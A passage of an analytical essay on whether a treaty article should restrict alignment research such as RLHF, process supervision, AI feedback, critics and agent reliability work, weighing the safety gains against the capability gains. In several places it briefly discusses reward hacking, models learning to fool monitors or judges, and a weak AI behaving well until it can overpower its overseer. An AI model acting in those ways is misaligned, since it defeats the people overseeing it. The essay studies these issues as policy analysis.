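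A developer would want officials to judge a base model by many attempts, because most reinforcement learning would then look like elicitation. This is reasonable for programming, where a company can run the base model 128 times, test every program and keep one that works. The company already had that ability, and reinforcement learning lets it get a working program with fewer attempts. For legal advice or the design of a laboratory experiment, no quick test can pick out the good answer. A base model that is right 2% of the time is nearly useless for such work, so a method that makes it right 90% of the time gives people something they didn't have. A rule on capability should therefore state how many attempts count, and allow many only where users can easily find the correct one.

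A limit on AI research should also state what officials compare a new method with. OpenAI's model scored 52.0 on SQuADv2 after plain RLHF and 69.9 when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RLHF. GPT-3 had scored 69.8, so the capability gain was large compared with plain RLHF but almost zero compared with GPT-3. If officials used plain RLHF as the baseline, the book's version of the limit would restrict research whose main effect was to let developers align a model without making it worse at other tasks.

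## Did RLHF research speed up AI development?

A training method can speed up AI development without raising a model's test scores, if it attracts customers and investors who pay for the next model. Critics of RLHF believe this happened with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and they could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

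That same month Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, published a defence of the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. His most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety researchers. They disagreed about how much later powerful AI would arrive if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF, and what alignment research would have lost. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but later events bear on some of Christiano's premises.

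### A baseline for harder problems

Christiano considered RLHF the simplest plausible approach to alignment. He expected it to have problems with more powerful systems, because people can't evaluate complicated plans well and because a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But by his account, most machine learning researchers before 2017 weren't interested in these problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons.

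Several proposed alignment techniques, like RLHF, train models on human judgements. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, whose verdicts become the training signal. Researchers couldn't test such a scheme until somebody had shown that a model can learn from a practical number of human judgements. They also needed plain RLHF as a baseline, since a more elaborate scheme is only worth using if it works better.

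Some people in the field replied that companies would need RLHF for their products anyway, so safety researchers could have left it to them and studied the problems that RLHF doesn't solve. Christiano conceded part of this. He wrote that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from debate on models the size of Curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. The early start was worth less than he had expected because much of the research it was meant to make possible had to wait for bigger models.

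Later experience supports his claim that researchers learn about failures by building the simple version. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that developers can't run RLHF for long, because the model soon learns to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Safety researchers had predicted this kind of failure, and RLHF let them study it in real products. No one knows whether they would have learned as much if they had started three years later.

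Christiano also argued that alignment researchers need engineering practice. If they avoided every problem whose solution makes AI useful, they might do no engineering and then struggle to implement their own proposals. But this practice also helps people build better models. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI, which Christiano later took over, had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models before it could apply RLHF to them. Christiano thinks the best argument against the safety researchers of that period is that they helped train language models. He thinks RLHF matters less. An official who reviewed only the published method would have missed the work on infrastructure and training.

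### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

In January 2023 Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. Habryka doubted this because ChatGPT had just come out, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

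Christiano pointed to other differences. The model behind ChatGPT was much stronger than the original GPT-3, and OpenAI had made it a conversational assistant that anybody could easily try, when few people had noticed how good language models were. He expected people to notice sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure because Habryka was using a broad definition of AI investment. Habryka had assumed a 2023 total of $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, so $10 billion would be a 2–5% increase. They still disagreed about how much time the extra investment saved.

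| Estimate by | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment | One to two weeks, or under a week if the increase lasts only a year |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Eight to sixteen weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thinks the money ChatGPT attracted goes more directly into building general AI, so each dollar counts for three to five times as much. If RLHF accounts for half the effect, his estimate implies that RLHF alone sped up AI development by four to eight weeks. After the UBS figures came out, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

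All of these numbers are guesses, as both men said. They also leave out Habryka's main worry, that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder. A speedup of a few weeks would hardly matter to a halt meant to last decades, but a larger and richer industry could prevent governments from agreeing on one.

ChatGPT's user numbers don't show how much RLHF contributed, because we don't know how popular ChatGPT would have been without it. Comparing two earlier OpenAI models is a fairer test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the difference may not be due to RLHF alone.

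A result from May 2023 supports Christiano's view. A team led by researchers at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases.

Average quality may be the wrong comparison, though, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took the episode as evidence that nobody could sell such a product. Another participant in the debate blamed poor training, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence for either view because it is a single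 case and the training method is unconfirmed.

Habryka's point matters even if he was wrong about Bing. If RLHF mainly helped by preventing offensive or embarrassing answers, then its safety benefit and its commercial benefit were the same thing, and officials could not allow one without the other. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues more generally that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers and investors and more acceptable to governments, just as nuclear bombs became worth building only because they don't go off at random. He admired Christiano's candour but thought he had only partly faced how much his work would hasten superintelligence. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extended this criticism to much of alignment research.

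Nielsen is probably right about the direction of the effect, but his argument doesn't show how large it is. Christiano also objected to the remedy. He said that keeping AI bad at doing what people want is like lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones. It might work, but it would hurt everyone who pays taxes in the meantime.

### Would others have developed RLHF anyway?

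Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. The basic idea was already old. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* includes TAMER, a 2008 method that learned a reward from people's scores of an agent's actions.

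Habryka replied that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half after GPT-3. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022, but Irving had moved there by then and was one of the project's leaders. This fits Habryka's view that the method depended on a small group of people. It would also fit Christiano's view if RLHF wasn't worth much to a company until the underlying models improved.

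The commercial motive for using RLHF was easy to see by early 2022. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post published shortly after OpenAI's results, said that even researchers who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because a model with about a hundredth of the parameters performed equally well. This was true in human ratings, though not on benchmarks. Other companies would probably have followed within a few years, even if no safety researcher had worked on RLHF after that point. It is much harder to say whether they would have started without the earlier papers.

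Another critic argued against Christiano that if RLHF was inevitable, safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it, and if it wasn't, they were responsible for the capability gains. Christiano answered that developing a method sooner matters even if somebody would have developed it later, and that capability gains are a downside to weigh against the benefits.

A little arithmetic shows what inevitability does to the argument. Suppose that safety researchers brought RLHF forward by t months, that each month was worth s to safety, and that each month cost c in faster AI development. Then

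net effect = t · (s − c)

If others were close behind, t is small, and the harm and the benefit shrink together. A harmful project therefore doesn't become good because someone else would soon have done it anyway. Whether the project was good or harmful depends on whether s was larger than c.

Having RLHF a month earlier probably had different effects on both safety and the pace of AI development at different times. In 2018 no language model was good enough for a mass-market product, so an extra month would have done little to speed up development, whereas in 2022 it could bring forward a product like ChatGPT. Christiano's best argument is that he did the work before it was commercially important. But he also admits that much of the follow-up research needed larger models, so the safety benefit of having RLHF earlier was also low in the early years.

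Rival methods offer some evidence on how hard RLHF was to replace. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from RLHF's own objective. Without the pretraining term, the model that maximises it gives answer y to prompt x with probability

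π(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)))

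DPO shows that by 2023 developers could train models on preferences much more simply than OpenAI had. But its inventors derived it from RLHF, so it is poor evidence that developers would have managed without RLHF. It also shows that a narrow rule could easily fail, because a ban that named reinforcement learning from human feedback wouldn't cover DPO, although both methods train a model toward the same objective.

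RLHF research may also have contributed to the later spread of reinforcement learning, a possibility that neither Christiano nor Habryka included in their estimates. In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly achieved large-scale reinforcement learning on a language model in an open-ended domain using true rewards rather than human approval. The next month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Other developers soon did the same in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

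This training doesn't need human preferences, but it does need people who know how to run reinforcement learning on large language models, and some of them had learned how from RLHF. If RLHF made reasoning models arrive months earlier, that could matter more than the investment ChatGPT attracted. But companies had strong reasons to try reinforcement learning on mathematics anyway, and OpenAI researchers had developed PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, for games and simulated robots. There is no good way to tell how much of the later progress depended on RLHF.

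### Is safety research only a small part of progress?

Christiano generally expects safety research to account for little of the overall progress in capabilities, because few people do it, they aren't trying to advance capabilities, and each additional researcher adds less in a crowded field. A critic replied that most machine learning researchers aren't trying to build general AI either, so safety researchers should be compared with the much smaller group who are.

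OpenAI's staffing gives this objection some support. In 2022, about 100 of its researchers worked on capabilities and 30 on alignment. Christiano himself predicted in December 2022 that leading companies would put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. If he was right, safety research at those companies won't stay small, and its side effects on capability may not either.

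The average is also a poor guide to any particular method. Most safety projects could have no effect on capability while one changes the industry. Christiano acknowledges that the details of a case can overturn the general expectation. Officials would need those details because they would be classifying particular methods.

He also thought avoiding RLHF would gain little time because, if developers left models hard to use, people would underestimate them for longer and then invest more suddenly once they saw what the models could do. This argument is weaker under a treaty that also caps computing power, because companies couldn't then respond by training much larger models. It would regain its force if the treaty collapsed.

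But Christiano also wrote that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment research or net positive, and that researchers should be able to explain which important failure their work addresses. He was keen on training systems to answer correctly when people can't easily check the answers, and on small demonstrations in which a weak AI behaves well until it can overpower a weak overseer.

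Even those demonstrations have critics. One compared them to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Another described a researcher who can't produce the bad behaviour until she also rewards the model for exploring its surroundings. If that works, she has shown other developers how to train more capable agents. Christiano thought most such experiments carry little risk, but he agreed that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own research and that outside oversight is reasonable.

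### Judging RLHF in 2017, 2020 and 2023

Suppose that the two versions of Article VIII had existed since 2017 and that an official had to classify RLHF at three different dates.

In 2017 the official sees a method tested on simulated robots and Atari games. The paper says that the method could extend the reach of machine learning, but authors often make such claims. OpenAI's first attempt to apply human feedback to language models, in the middle of that year, doesn't look promising enough to scale up. Neither version of the article would clearly apply, because nobody is using the method to build frontier models. A refusal would stop a line of alignment research based on a guess.

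By the end of 2020, GPT-3 existed and OpenAI had used human feedback to train models that summarise text. People preferred their summaries to those of much larger models trained only on examples. Christiano considered the method nearly ready for use in products. The book's version would have restricted further work at that point, because a smaller model that does the job of a larger one makes AI more efficient to use. The November version would probably have allowed it, since better summaries are a long way from superintelligence.

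In 2023 the official can see that ChatGPT has changed the industry, but by then RLHF is public and several companies have teams that can use it.

| Date | Evidence available | Book's version | November version | What a refusal could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Games and simulated robots | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Could delay the method by years, for no reason that anyone can yet show |
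| 2020 | Better summaries from smaller models | Restricts | Probably permits | Could still delay products such as ChatGPT |
| 2023 | A mass-market product and a race between companies | Restricts | Probably permits, but the notes would restrict | Could limit further improvements, but can't withdraw the method |

This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects. Officials couldn't have escaped it by asking experts. Habryka recalled, though he said he might have the details wrong, that Christiano had thought RLHF was unlikely to have as large a commercial effect as it later did. Christiano had reasoned that if the lack of RLHF were holding back products, people who cared about capabilities would already be working on it. Officials would be unlikely to predict the method's effects better than one of its inventors.

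Better forecasts wouldn't have been enough either, because neither version of Article VIII counts extra investment as an effect of research. The book's version would have restricted RLHF in 2020 for making models cheaper to use, without requiring the official to consider whether it might start a race. But restricting whatever attracts investors would be the wrong way to fill this gap. If Christiano is right about ChatGPT, a simple chat window and free access did much to attract investment, and no sensible treaty would ban those.

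An official could instead approve RLHF for a particular kind and size of model and decide again whenever the developer wanted to go further. OpenAI would then have needed new permission in 2018, when it set up a larger team to apply the method to language models, and again before it used the method in products. At each point the official would have had more evidence than in 2017 and more influence than in 2023. But OpenAI published its results along the way, and anyone who read them could have continued the work in a country outside the agreement.

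## Reward models, step-by-step supervision and AI feedback

In RLHF, a reward model supplies the signal that trains a language model. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, filter training data or score each step of a model's reasoning. Alignment researchers developed some of these uses so that people could supervise AI systems more reliably. The same uses make models better at mathematics and programming.

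### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to one question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer, all without retraining the language model.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability p. A judge approves right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, and the system returns one of the approved answers at random. As n grows, the share of returned answers that are right approaches

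accuracy = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The table shows the result for a model that is right 20% of the time. If the judge approves nothing, the system returns an answer at random.

| Judge | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | Very many answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 20% | 49% | 69% | 69% |
| Approves 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones | 20% | 55% | 89% | 92% |
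| Makes no mistakes | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% |

With the first judge, using more than 16 answers barely improves accuracy, because the judge's mistakes limit it. A better judge raises accuracy by another 20 points with the same language model.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested the idea at OpenAI on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions. They trained a judge, called a verifier, on 100 answers to each training problem, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Using the verifier to choose among 100 answers raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Scores rose as the number of answers increased to about 400 and then fell, because a longer search turns up more wrong answers that the verifier rates highly. The paper's stated aim was to improve reasoning, and it presented verifiers as an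 alternative to ever larger models.

Best-of-n selection would weaken a treaty that limits only training. A 6-billion-parameter model needs about a thirtieth of the training computation of a 175-billion-parameter model that reads the same text. Writing 100 answers with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as writing one with the large model, but Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't cap the computation used to run a model. Article VIII might not cover best-of-n selection either, because the method leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

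Developers can also make the gain permanent by fine-tuning the model on the selected answers, so that it produces similar ones on the first attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, filtered training data this way when it built its reasoning model R1.

### Marking every step

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, for example when two mistakes in a drug dose calculation cancel out. Outcome supervision would reward this answer because it scores only the result, whereas process supervision scores each step and would penalise the first mistake. The safety argument for process supervision is that a model trained only on results may learn any method that produces them, including methods its developers can't follow or wouldn't accept.

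Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind, also on GSM8K, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They counted wrong final answers and had people check how often a right answer rested on flawed reasoning. Every system in the table used a reward model to choose among 96 answers.

| What the training relied on | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
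|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Solutions written by people | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Solutions written by people, then a reward model trained on marked steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training a model to imitate human solutions cut flawed reasoning by almost two thirds compared with training on final answers only, but reduced wrong answers by less than two percentage points. Among the findings on step-by-step supervision, this comes closest to showing a safety gain separate from a capability gain. However, the measurements are noisy. For the system trained only on final answers, the rate of flawed reasoning was 2.1% if two raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

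The second row is surprising because that reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed better with people's marks for individual steps than with its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

OpenAI ran a much larger comparison the next year in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), using MATH, a benchmark of harder, competition-style problems. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the solutions, and people labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training data contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, but if one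 step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems when this reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, more than when it used a reward model trained on outcomes. On over 200 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions for each, process supervision scored 72.9% and outcome supervision 63.8%. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using a large reward model instead of human labellers. Process supervision again produced better results.

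Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt the method. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limited the claim to mathematics and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the result would hold elsewhere.

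The experiment supports only the capability half of this claim, because it measured how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. The researchers deliberately didn't use the reward model to train the solution-writing model, so they couldn't test whether process supervision makes a model's reasoning more honest or easier to follow. A commenter raised much the same objection in the discussion of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The evidence that process supervision improves the reasoning itself comes mainly from DeepMind's smaller study.

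Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind found that process supervision had little advantage on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of feedback. DeepMind's labellers had marked 1,560 solutions, and OpenAI's results suggest that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. With more labels, process supervision performs better than outcome supervision. An official who approved the method based on a small trial could therefore have missed most of its effect on capability.

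### Reasoning models and their ancestry

The reasoning models that followed mostly learned from outcomes. OpenAI published few details of how it trained its reasoning model o1, but *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gives a much fuller account. An early version of the model, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human demonstrations or preferences. A program checked its final answers in mathematics and ran its code against tests.

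For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer i received a reward r_i. The training algorithm turned the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero's score for single attempts on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

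DeepSeek had tried process supervision and given it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, says that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and that using a learned judge can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek used learned reward models only for general requests, where no program can check the answer. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

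Training on checkable answers has since become the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card states that OpenAI's reasoning models still learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

How much of this came from alignment work depends on whether one looks at the people or the method. OpenAI's credits for o1 name 21 "foundational contributors". Four of them co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and a fifth, Francis Song, had worked on DeepMind's study. But those projects were never purely about alignment. Lightman said in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* that his team's early aim was to make models better at mathematical reasoning. Another foundational contributor, Noam Brown, had built poker-playing AI before joining OpenAI. He told the investment firm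 Sequoia Capital that o1 followed years of research, much of which hadn't worked out.

The method itself draws less on alignment research. Rewarding a system for winning or for a correct result is much older than RLHF, and even DeepMind's process supervision study used a training procedure from game-playing AI. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without graded steps or human preferences. A ban on process supervision in 2022 might have slowed some of the people who built o1, but it wouldn't have covered DeepSeek's method.

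Researchers have since returned to process supervision as a way to improve reasoning. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and three American universities, uses it to give a model credit for the correct steps in a solution that later goes wrong. The paper notes that the step scores are often noisy. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with checks that a program can run on each step, because a model can game a learned judge as easily on steps as on answers.

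Reasoning models have also helped safety work. OpenAI (2024) reported in the o1 system card that the model could reason about its safety policies before answering a dangerous request, which made it harder to trick into breaking them. The company added that training models to reason before they answer could also increase the risks that come with greater intelligence.

### AI feedback and critics

Human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead. The best-known method is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Developers write a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A model then uses the same principles to choose the better answer from each of many pairs. These choices replace human judgements about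 harm when the developers train the reward model.

Anthropic wanted to test whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and to make the rules behind a model's behaviour easier to inspect. It also wanted a model that explains its objections to harmful requests instead of giving evasive answers, and a way to change the rules without collecting new human labels. Explaining objections would make the model more useful, and changing the rules without new labels would speed up its development, so both are capability effects.

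Developers can use AI feedback to judge more than harm. DeepSeek had an earlier model compare each pair of answers for helpfulness four times, then trained R1's helpfulness reward model on the 66,000 pairs with clear differences.

AI feedback is one approach to scalable oversight, which tries to help people evaluate AI outputs they can't judge well unaided. Another is to train critic models that point out mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers argued that a typical person could no longer consistently evaluate models' work without help, and they trained critics to find bugs in code so that human reviewers would miss fewer.

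A critic model that points out mistakes to a reviewer can also point them out to the model that made them. *DeepCritic* (2025) presents critics as a route to both oversight and continuous improvement. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one model answers, a second criticises the answer and the first revises it. The stated motive is scalable oversight, but the reported benefits include a higher performance ceiling. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that criticism from a weak model can improve a stronger one on both reasoning and alignment benchmarks. This could help people oversee AI, since they may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but it also lets a developer improve its strongest model without a stronger teacher.

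The formula for best-of-n selection shows why a better judge usually makes training more effective. When a judge approves fewer wrong answers, more of the selected answers are right, whether the developer shows them to users or trains on them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a cycle in which a better judge helps train a better model, whose outputs then improve the judge. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs and used it to train a model that writes proofs. As the proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek used more computation to verify and automatically label new ones, then improved the verifier with them. Developers could also get more out of human feedback than before. *EnGRICH* (2026) improved an AI judge by adding human critiques to at most 12,000 of the judge's 60,000 training comparisons.

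An accurate reward model can still train a model slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the model being trained tends to write. A reward model that scored every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49 would always rank right answers above wrong ones, but it would give reinforcement learning a very weak signal. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from a reward model's accuracy alone how much it would raise capability.

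### Narrower versions

Refusals are the easiest part to separate from capability work. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The model classifies each response on its own and can't rank two harmless proofs by quality, so it would be of little use to a capability project. Used alone, though, it would give the maximum reward to a model that refused everything. DeepSeek balanced it with the helpfulness reward model, which does make the product more useful. A regulator could let safety researchers use an existing helpfulness model for this purpose and restrict only the development of better ones.

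A reward model for honesty is harder to keep narrow. If it detects false statements, best-of-n selection can use it to find true ones, and in mathematics it would simply be a judge of correct answers. Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance is a more limited aim. Ordinary training on checked answers gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when such training teaches a model to bluff. If a wrong answer instead costs λ points, a model that is right with probability p gains by answering only when

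p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 3, it should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. To limit the capability gain further, developers could train only the decision to answer or decline and leave the answers to the unchanged model. The safety benefit could still be large. The error rate of DeepMind's best systems fell from about 13% to 2.7% when they could decline 30% of the questions. The November version of Article VIII would allow this method, but the book's version would probably restrict it even with that limit, because people can use a model more efficiently when they know which answers to trust.

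The narrow version of constitutional AI uses a constitution that covers only harm. This keeps most of the safety gain, but a developer could replace the principles with ones about writing better code without changing the rest of the system. Inspectors would have to see the principles and the training prompts, because they couldn't tell from the method's name what the model was being trained to do.

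Critics and step-by-step reward models can be used purely as monitors, flagging suspicious steps for a human reviewer without training or selecting anything. That would preserve their value for oversight, and perhaps increase it, because a model that never trains against a monitor has less opportunity to learn how to fool it. But this limits only how people use the monitor, and anyone who has its weights can start using it for best-of-n selection within hours. Restricting research on critics and reward models would stop both uses, so a rule meant to preserve monitoring would have to control who holds these models and what they connect them to.

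## Reliability and robustness work that makes autonomous agents deployable

An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending payments. A monitor can flag a bad action, but the agent may have deleted a file or paid the wrong person before anyone reads the warning. Companies that want agents to work unsupervised therefore need them to make fewer mistakes. Research that reduces these mistakes prevents accidents and also lets companies give agents work that staff would otherwise do.

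Reliability means doing a task correctly every time, and robustness means still doing it when the inputs are unusual or hostile. Alignment is about what the agent is trying to do. An agent that handles refund claims for a shop is unreliable if it approves a claim on one run and rejects the identical claim on the next. It isn't robust if it handles ordinary claims well but fails when a customer writes in slang. It is misaligned if it rejects valid claims because its training rewarded low payouts, and it might do this with perfect reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user never intended.

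### How mistakes add up over a long task

Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, then

chance of success = p^n

| Chance of getting each step right | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% |

These two agents would score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps. The second finishes a 500-step job more than half the time and the first almost never does, but an official who saw only the test scores might well call the difference trivial.

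An agent can get the same benefit by catching and fixing its mistakes. If it fixes a share r of its wrong steps, the chance that a step stays wrong falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with p = 0.99 that fixes nine mistakes out of ten does as well as one with p = 0.999 that fixes none. Agents seem to have improved partly in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

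The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that failures are independent, which doesn't fit real tasks well. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, runs each model several times on each of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Many failures must therefore come from something in the task that the model can't do. Greater consistency would help with the mixed third, but the tasks that GPT-5 always fails probably require new abilities.

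### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in a human expert's working time) at which the model has a given chance of success. It fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in RLHF. Setting the chance to 80% gives

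80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A company that accepts one failure in two could give the model a twelve-hour task, but one that accepts only one failure in five must limit it to tasks about a tenth as long.

Reliability work could close part of this gap. If errors were independent and equally likely, the 50% horizon would be only 3.1 times the 80% horizon (log 0.5 / log 0.8). The tenfold ratio is therefore another sign that some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length. METR's choice of curve also exaggerates the gap. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. When METR counted every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success,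 the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. Several corrections for errors in the estimated task lengths gave ratios of five or six.

In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. The uncertainty is already large below 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondhand report from Blockchain.News, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is well within the range the tasks cover, but METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

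Lengthening tasks by the same factor doesn't always make them harder by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons lies in the range where longer tasks do get harder.

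Agents do worse in real workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time in the company's own work has grown far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

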